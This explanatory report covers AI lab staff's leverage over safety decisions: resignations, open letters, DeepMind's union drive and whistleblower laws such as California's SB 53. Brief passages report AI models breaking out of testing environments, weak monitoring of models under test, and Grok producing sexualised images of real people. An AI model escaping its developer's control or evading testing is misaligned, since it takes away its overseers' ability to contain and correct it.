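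### The departures and open letter of 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever, a co-founder, had voted as a director to dismiss Altman and then signed the staff letter. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

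Leike and Sutskever both had excellent outside options. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved their team and divided its work among other teams. The board set up a safety committee that month, with Altman as one of its first members. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over OpenAI's alignment research but left for Anthropic in August.

The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

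1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

Most of the 13 signatories had already left their companies, and all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They made no threats, so a company that ignored them risked only some bad publicity. OpenAI had partly met the first demand two weeks earlier, when it withdrew its non-disparagement agreements. Companies have the strongest reasons to refuse the fourth demand, because it would let an employee decide when to publish company secrets.

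### Petitions and resignations at Google DeepMind

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google responded by deciding not to renew the contract.

Google employees had less success in April 2026, when more than 600 of them petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a new Pentagon contract. Google signed it anyway. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). The 2018 Maven letter had several times as many signatures, which may explain part of the difference. Google may also have wanted military customers more in 2026 than in 2018.

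At least two DeepMind employees left over the contract. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in July after months of urging stronger restrictions. He said the contract lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

The other was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using less energy to run the electricity grid. She had first objected to Google's cloud computing contract with Israel. She wrote to her immediate colleagues, asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting and posted news articles on internal channels. By her account, a senior manager refused the discussion, and the company deleted articles that contained the word "genocide". Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon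 contract, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

Liguori then criticised Google publicly, despite a clause in her employment contract that forbade her to do so for life. She told Breese she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of a lawsuit was different. Researchers still at the company also challenged the clause, warning that it could silence concerns about AI safety, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November, about two weeks after Liguori resigned, a Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. Google also said it would ease the terms for new employees.

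Google therefore made a concession on what former staff could say but kept the military contracts. Like OpenAI's 2024 reversal over exit agreements, the concession required the company to give up little.

### The attempt to form a union

DeepMind's staff in London have also tried to organise permanently. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as unions, in a campaign to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's technology. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind supported the request, but this figure covers only staff who had already joined the union. Google told Fortune (2026) that no vote to unionise had taken place.

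Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to hold talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that resolves disputes between unions and employers, to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

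*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, as of the start of December, a union vote was expected soon. Union representation would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people. Organisers want staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that lets armies automate killing. Google argues that the law lets staff negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. Compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers only pay, hours and holidays, so the unions could win the vote and still have no right to bargain over a military contract or a model release. Staff would at least have a lasting organisation, which a petition does not create.

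### A letter that employers supported

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement says competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, so it does not ask any company to do so.

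The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Both companies endorsed the statement from their official accounts, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), so signing was fairly safe for their employees. It may have taken more courage at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opposing argument the same day, although Meta's chief scientist signed.

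The 394 signatories at OpenAI were fewer than a tenth of its staff, compared with the 97% who had backed Altman. It makes sense for researchers who think every lab is racing to direct their demands at a government, since a concession from one lab might mainly help its rivals. But because the largest letter by AI staff demanded nothing from their employers, it is little evidence of how much leverage staff have over those employers.

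### What a resignation changes

People disagree about whether these departures do any good, and some argue that they inform the public and regulators. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a recent example. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Three senators from opposite ends of the debate joined the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify at a hearing alongside representatives of the largest AI companies.

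Coxon had worked on pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, so he was warning about work he had done himself. But politicians already had reasons to worry, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments. His warning was also general, and politicians can back a bill much more easily than they can pass it.

Former employees can also influence a specific decision. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a court for permission to file a brief against a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The next month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. Other groups had pressed for the same outcome, and Elon Musk was suing over the restructuring, so the former employees were only partly responsible.

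Another view is that resignations remove the people a lab most needs to hear from. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after its leaders left. The union campaign lost an active member when Liguori resigned. She told Breese that she saw value in fighting from the inside, but that the mental toll had become too great. But Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power before he left, so he might have achieved little by staying.

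The most pessimistic view is that labs simply replace whoever leaves. According to the Zeki figures, OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring researchers and engineers much faster than they lose them. The Pentagon contract remained in place after the petition and both DeepMind resignations. None of the resignations described here visibly delayed a model.

Some people are harder to replace than these figures suggest. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that the company worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years, and that the technology changes too quickly for new staff to catch up easily. They were campaigning for a union, so they had an interest in sounding indispensable, but their point about new staff is plausible.

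All three views can be true of the same departure. Leike told the public something about OpenAI's priorities when he resigned, but his exit left the company with one fewer senior critic and did not stop its next release. There is good evidence that departures inform outsiders and that publicity can change the rules on what former staff may say, but much less that individual exits change decisions about models or contracts.

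### Why a joint threat costs the employer more

In the earlier example, a lab would not accept a month's delay costing $50 million to avoid a 50% chance of losing one researcher whose departure would cost it $3 million.

Now suppose that only ten people at the lab can run a set of safety tests, and all ten threaten to leave together. If one person left, the other nine could cover the work and train a replacement, but nobody could do so if all ten left. If this held up the release by three months, the lab would lose $150 million, and the expected cost of refusing would be $75 million. The lab would then do better to accept the one-month delay, so ten ordinary researchers would have as much leverage as the superstar in the earlier example. If the losses from the ten departures simply added up to $30 million, the expected cost of refusing would be $15 million, and the lab would still refuse.

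A threat to leave gives testers leverage only if the lab will not release the model without their tests. A lab willing to skip the tests loses much less when the testers leave.

Acting together also protects the people who take part. Suppose a company responds to a letter by dismissing three signatories at random, and each of them loses $800,000 as a result.

| Number of signatories | Chance of dismissal | Expected loss for each |
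|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | $800,000 |
| 10 | 30% | $240,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $24,000 |
| 747 | 0.4% | About $3,200 |

A researcher who thinks signing is worth $100,000 would break even with 24 signatories and refuse to sign with fewer. If everybody waits for 24 others to sign first, nobody signs, even if hundreds would like to. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough. The 2023 OpenAI letter began with about 500 names, so people who signed later that day took very little risk.

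Large numbers also encourage free riding. If the hundredth signature raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $1,000 to a researcher who values the change at $1 million, much less than the $24,000 expected loss. People who sign anyway must have other reasons, such as conviction, loyalty to colleagues or discomfort at being one of the few who refused.

A strike has an advantage over a threat to resign. Strikers normally intend to return, so they do not need a job elsewhere and can put pressure on the employer without giving up their unvested shares. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the labs "cannot afford strikes", though she said she was not predicting one soon.

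### Why staff find it hard to organise

OpenAI's staff could agree in 2023 because their demand was simple, and anyone could see whether the board had met it. A demand for safer development is harder to specify because colleagues may disagree about which tests matter, how long they should take, and whether a delay would help a less careful rival. Confidentiality rules may also prevent a researcher from showing worrying results to people on other teams, let alone at other labs.

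A joint threat to leave also needs somewhere for everyone to go. Microsoft had the money and computing power to take 770 people, but evaluators such as METR are too small to hire even a large safety team. A rival lab might hire such a team, but only if it wanted the whole group, and people who distrust every lab would gain little by moving to another one. Employer concentration may therefore weaken a group's threat even when each member could find a job alone.

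Money can also divide staff, because long-serving employees may have sold some shares while recent recruits still have most of theirs to lose. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other occupations. Steinhorn attributes the difference partly to high pay and stock options. The DeepMind organisers think their position could get worse, and want to unionise before companies can say AI has made researchers replaceable.

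Formal organisation is also slow. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, whereas the DeepMind unions were still waiting for a ballot seven months after asking for recognition, which is long enough for a lab to release several models.

Staff at several labs would need a common demand to campaign together. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more concerned about AI's threat to human existence than about military contracts. The same employee said that some Anthropic employees were interested in organising, particularly over corporate governance that would centralise power.

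### Successes and silences that outsiders miss

The public record consists mostly of disputes that went badly. If a researcher asks for another test and the manager agrees, nobody resigns or writes an open letter. A company that makes a concession to keep a researcher has reason not to publicize it, because others might ask for the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers at a lab have a serious concern during a year. Forty say nothing. The other 60 raise it, and managers fix the problem in 45 cases. Of the remaining 15, 12 drop the matter and three resign in public. Outsiders see three failures and no successes, although raising a concern worked in 75% of cases. They also don't see the 40 who said nothing, and may conclude that worried employees usually speak up.

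Public accounts miss some cases where researchers succeeded, so they understate researchers' leverage. They also miss cases where researchers stayed silent, which makes researchers look freer to speak than they are. Nobody outside the labs knows which group of cases is larger.

Outsiders cannot always tell why a safety researcher left. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had left shortly before the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real people. None of the three gave a reason. They may have objected to xAI's approach or had better offers.

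Researchers who publicly explain why they resigned are not typical. Leike could join a rival lab almost at once, and Coxon had no Anthropic shares to protect. A researcher with a large unvested grant and no offer from another lab is much less likely to resign and explain why in public, so the number of public resignations is a poor guide to how free such a researcher feels to object.

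## Laws and company policies that protect people who speak

Laws and company policies can make it easier for a researcher with few other options to object. In the threshold model, they can change the chance of dismissal, the loss from dismissal, the penalty for speaking, and the chance that an objection changes the decision.

The table uses the earlier example of a researcher who would give up $1 million for an extra month of testing. Here the researcher has a poor outside option and faces the $70,000 expected penalty.

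| What changes | Remedies that aim at it | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $100,000 | $230,000 | Stays silent |
| Chance of dismissal falls from 20% to 10% | Bans on retaliation, anonymous channels | $100,000 | $150,000 | Stays silent |
| Loss from dismissal falls from $800,000 to $400,000 | Reinstatement, damages, comparable jobs elsewhere | $100,000 | $150,000 | Stays silent |
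| Penalty disappears | Bans on gag clauses, legal funds | $100,000 | $160,000 | Stays silent |
| Chance of being heard rises from 10% to 20% | Reports to directors, stronger regulators, outside evaluators | $200,000 | $230,000 | Stays silent |
| Penalty disappears and chance of dismissal falls to 10% | A combination | $100,000 | $80,000 | Speaks |

One remedy might be enough if the numbers were different. But a law that only bans gag clauses will do little for someone who mainly fears losing their job.

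### Conduct that is dangerous but legal

A researcher who thinks a lab has tested a model too briefly may have no violation to report, because no law sets a minimum length for the tests. Most whistleblower laws would then not protect the researcher.

Sayidali and colleagues explain that US federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when government employees make them. Private employees are usually protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 also covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, which could help DeepMind's staff in London.

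Lawmakers can close the gap by protecting reports of danger itself. They can also make it illegal for a lab to break its safety promises. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, it protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Contractors are excluded. Most safety researchers would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might not.

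The danger also has to be very large. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
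- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk to 49 people would not qualify, and neither would a huge cyberattack that a person directed. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but early test results seldom show whether 50 people or five might be hurt.

The law's other approach may prove more useful. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about it. If a lab promises a month of testing in its framework and stops after a week, any employee can report the violation without estimating how many people might die. However, labs write their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise little.

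**Who can receive a report.** The statute (reproduced on FindLaw) protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention journalists, the public, or outside evaluators. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

In October 2026, OpenAI reportedly fired three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. SB 53 would probably not protect conversations with Redwood or METR, even about a catastrophic risk, though it would protect a covered employee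 who took the same concern to the attorney general.

Under SB 53, an employee who sues over a dismissal must show that retaliation probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees in deciding whether to. If the order kept a researcher employed, their shares would presumably keep vesting. In the earlier equity example, $125,000 of shares vested each month, so a temporary order could matter more than damages years later.

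The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine would hardly influence a company deciding whether to delay a model. The threat of a lawsuit is a better deterrent because it could bring damages and publicity.

SB 53 does more to protect people who report concerns than to ensure that anyone acts on their reports. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that the state office receiving companies' incident reports lacks clear powers to make them change their practices. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of covered employees' reports, according to PolicyRisk, which should at least show whether people are using the law.

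### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 does not. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March removed these protections while bringing most of the act closer to California's law. The amended text on the New York State Senate website lets members of the public report critical safety incidents but does not give anyone a right to sue over violations.

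The loss is smaller than it looks because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. The New York law covers contractors and, according to LawAI, reports of significant harm to even one person. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so the New York law will help relatively few of their researchers.

Illinois kept its protections in SB 315, which requires developers to tell employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*). The law also provides internal reporting processes and amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). These rules take effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

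The European Union has the widest protection for people who report. From August 2026, Article 87 of its AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that California's SB 53 leaves out relatives, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

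The directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. It defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of EU rules, so it covers some dangerous but legal conduct, though not all. The AI Act makes more of that conduct unlawful by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

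A report to the European Commission may also have a better chance of being heard, because the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. It is less clear how much the EU's whistleblower directive would help someone in San Francisco whose contract falls under Californian law, or DeepMind's staff in London, who are also outside the EU.

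### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten to qualify.

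The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about foreign spies would probably have qualified, at least if he had made it to a manager.

Under the bill, a worker who won a case could get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Contracts could not waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first. The bill lists back pay but not equity, so courts might have to decide whether it covers unvested shares, which are often the larger loss.

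The bill also forbids employers from blacklisting people or discriminating against them after they leave. This provision is the most relevant to employer concentration, because a damaged reputation matters most when few labs are hiring. But blacklisting would be very hard to prove if it happened in a private phone call between two executives.

Protected reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company with authority over the problem. As in California, the list does not include journalists or evaluators. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

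| Law | Who can report | Does it cover danger without a violation? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No specific protection | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Employees | Its change to the Whistleblower Act covers violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
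| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | Partly | In force |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, contractors, former staff | Yes | Not enacted |

In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it and the Senate sent it to a committee. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

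Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The amendment will matter only if it is in the final text. Sayidali and colleagues mention another possible route, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower protections.

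### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

Existing securities law already protects some communications. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements:

- barred criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC;
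- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- made staff give up any reward the government might pay them for reporting.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. The complainants therefore didn't need to show that OpenAI had sued or punished anyone. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities had agreed to pay $18 million over client agreements that broke the same rule.

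OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company. It may have found no violation, settled the matter informally or given it a low priority.

The rule lowers the penalty only for speaking to the SEC about securities violations. Misleading investors about a model's safety might be such a violation, though the model being unsafe is not one in itself. A violation becomes easier to argue as labs list on the stock market. Anthropic's prospectus made detailed statements about risk, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

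### How often whistleblowers suffer

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of them. The paper gives a range because the facts of some cases are unclear.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
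| Harm to career prospects | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Whistleblowing often ended badly, but most of the 30 were not fired, and some did well afterwards.

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and an advocacy group. Retaliation makes a story more newsworthy, so the rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers may be lower than in these cases. Like the public record on AI labs, the lists also miss quiet successes and people who never spoke. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%.

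Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of the paper's cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40%. The people in these cases spoke anyway, so both obstacles may be more common among those who didn't. If doubt deters people about as much as fear does, a law that only punishes retaliation addresses about half of what holds them back.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval provide better evidence that such laws can work. They found that injuries fell substantially in US states that banned retaliatory firing. This finding is all the more persuasive because workers who no longer fear dismissal should be more willing to report injuries, which would raise the recorded number. Employers may have removed hazards because workers complained, or because they expected complaints.

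A worker can usually see that a machine is missing a guard, and both the worker and the employer know how to fix it. A researcher's worry about an untested model is harder to verify, and the company may sincerely disagree. A ban on retaliation should still make the researcher more willing to raise the worry, but it is less likely to lead to a fix than it is for the machine.

### The labs' own channels

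OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic promised that year to let staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. SB 53 now requires every large developer to have an anonymous channel for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. It must also share reports and responses with its directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

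Quarterly reports to directors make concerns more likely to be heard, because a manager responsible for a launch can no longer suppress a concern alone. But the reports may still be too slow. If a researcher objects to a release three weeks away, the company could easily release the model before the directors learn of the objection.

Anonymity lowers the chance of dismissal only if the company doesn't identify the employee. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote many reports, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. A lab could also let its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, run the channel. An employee can use the channel on the basis of a good-faith belief, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no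 claim under this part of the law.

A channel for raising concerns achieves little if executives are unpersuaded, as OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in shows. Constantin describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The company carried on despite the warning, though nothing in this account suggests that it punished the two employees.

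The letter also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A written promise that covered named evaluators would fill a gap in both SB 53 and the federal bill. Staff could rely on the promise more if the company put it in its SB 53 framework, since violating the framework is illegal.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements that let its four embedded assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

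These arrangements could help a worried researcher in two ways. An evaluator who sees the same test results can confirm the concern, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss as one person's opinion. The evaluator can also raise the concern without risking a job at the lab or unvested shares, so the researcher might not have to speak at all.

Evaluators still depend on labs for access, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation. Losing access to one lab would harm METR less if it had access to several, so employer concentration affects evaluators as well as researchers.

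Staff also need to know what they may tell evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three critics of the labs, points to the timing of OpenAI's dismissals. In late September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. Two days later the company fired Korbak, its contact with METR. These actions don't necessarily conflict, because a lab can welcome evaluators and still punish someone who bypasses its procedures. But staff will be candid with evaluators only if those procedures are clear.

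The accord has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding". Koch argues that under such a voluntary system a company shares only what it wants to, and notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face announced the breach.

### Improving researchers' outside options

**Rewards.** The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Beri and Baker recommend a similar program for AI and suggest a higher share because researchers may give up lucrative careers. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive only $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum $1 million fine under SB 53. The researcher in the table would lose $800,000 if dismissed, and one with unvested equity could lose several million.

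The reward is also uncertain. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers. Many of those tips were worthless and awards often come years later, so a well-informed insider's chances are better than these numbers suggest, but few people would resign because of those chances.

An EU-sized fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a lab with $20 billion in turnover, and a reward of a tenth of that would be $60 million. The EU does not pay such rewards, and Collier's model suggests that very large ones could lead labs to tell their staff less. Rewards are also paid only when a violation leads to a penalty, so they don't help a researcher who reports something dangerous but legal.

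SB 53 lets a court order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins in court. A legal fund could pay for a lawyer from the start, including for advice on whether a planned disclosure is lawful. Early advice may be more useful than help in court, because it can prevent a breach that would give the company grounds to dismiss the employee.

Funds cannot easily replace a researcher's income. Paying 20 dismissed researchers $1 million each for a year would cost $20 million, before counting their equity. A smaller payment could still help recent recruits who have little savings, just as higher unemployment benefits led more workers to report safety problems.

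**Noncompete bans** would help most at DeepMind in Britain and hardly at all in California, which already has one. They let researchers take other jobs already open to them but don't create new employers.

Independent jobs with access to frontier models may be the most valuable remedy for people who care mainly about the work. In an earlier example, a researcher stood to gain $100,000 from speaking, but the expected loss from losing safety work alone was $120,000. If an independent evaluator offered a job with the same pay, and the researcher valued its work half as much, the expected loss would fall to $60,000 and the researcher would speak.

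There are currently too few such jobs outside the labs, and they pay less. Audit laws could increase the number. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, although New York dropped its audit requirement in March. OpenAI has endorsed a plan to make third-party safety reviews mandatory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If such laws created 100 technical jobs, that would be four times the number of technical staff METR now lists.

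Whether an auditor would hire someone a lab had just fired would depend largely on who chose and paid the auditor. An auditor that relied on three or four labs for its income, including that one, would have good reason not to. A public body that assigned auditors to labs and paid them from an industry levy could hire that person more freely, provided the labs could not reject individual members of the audit team.
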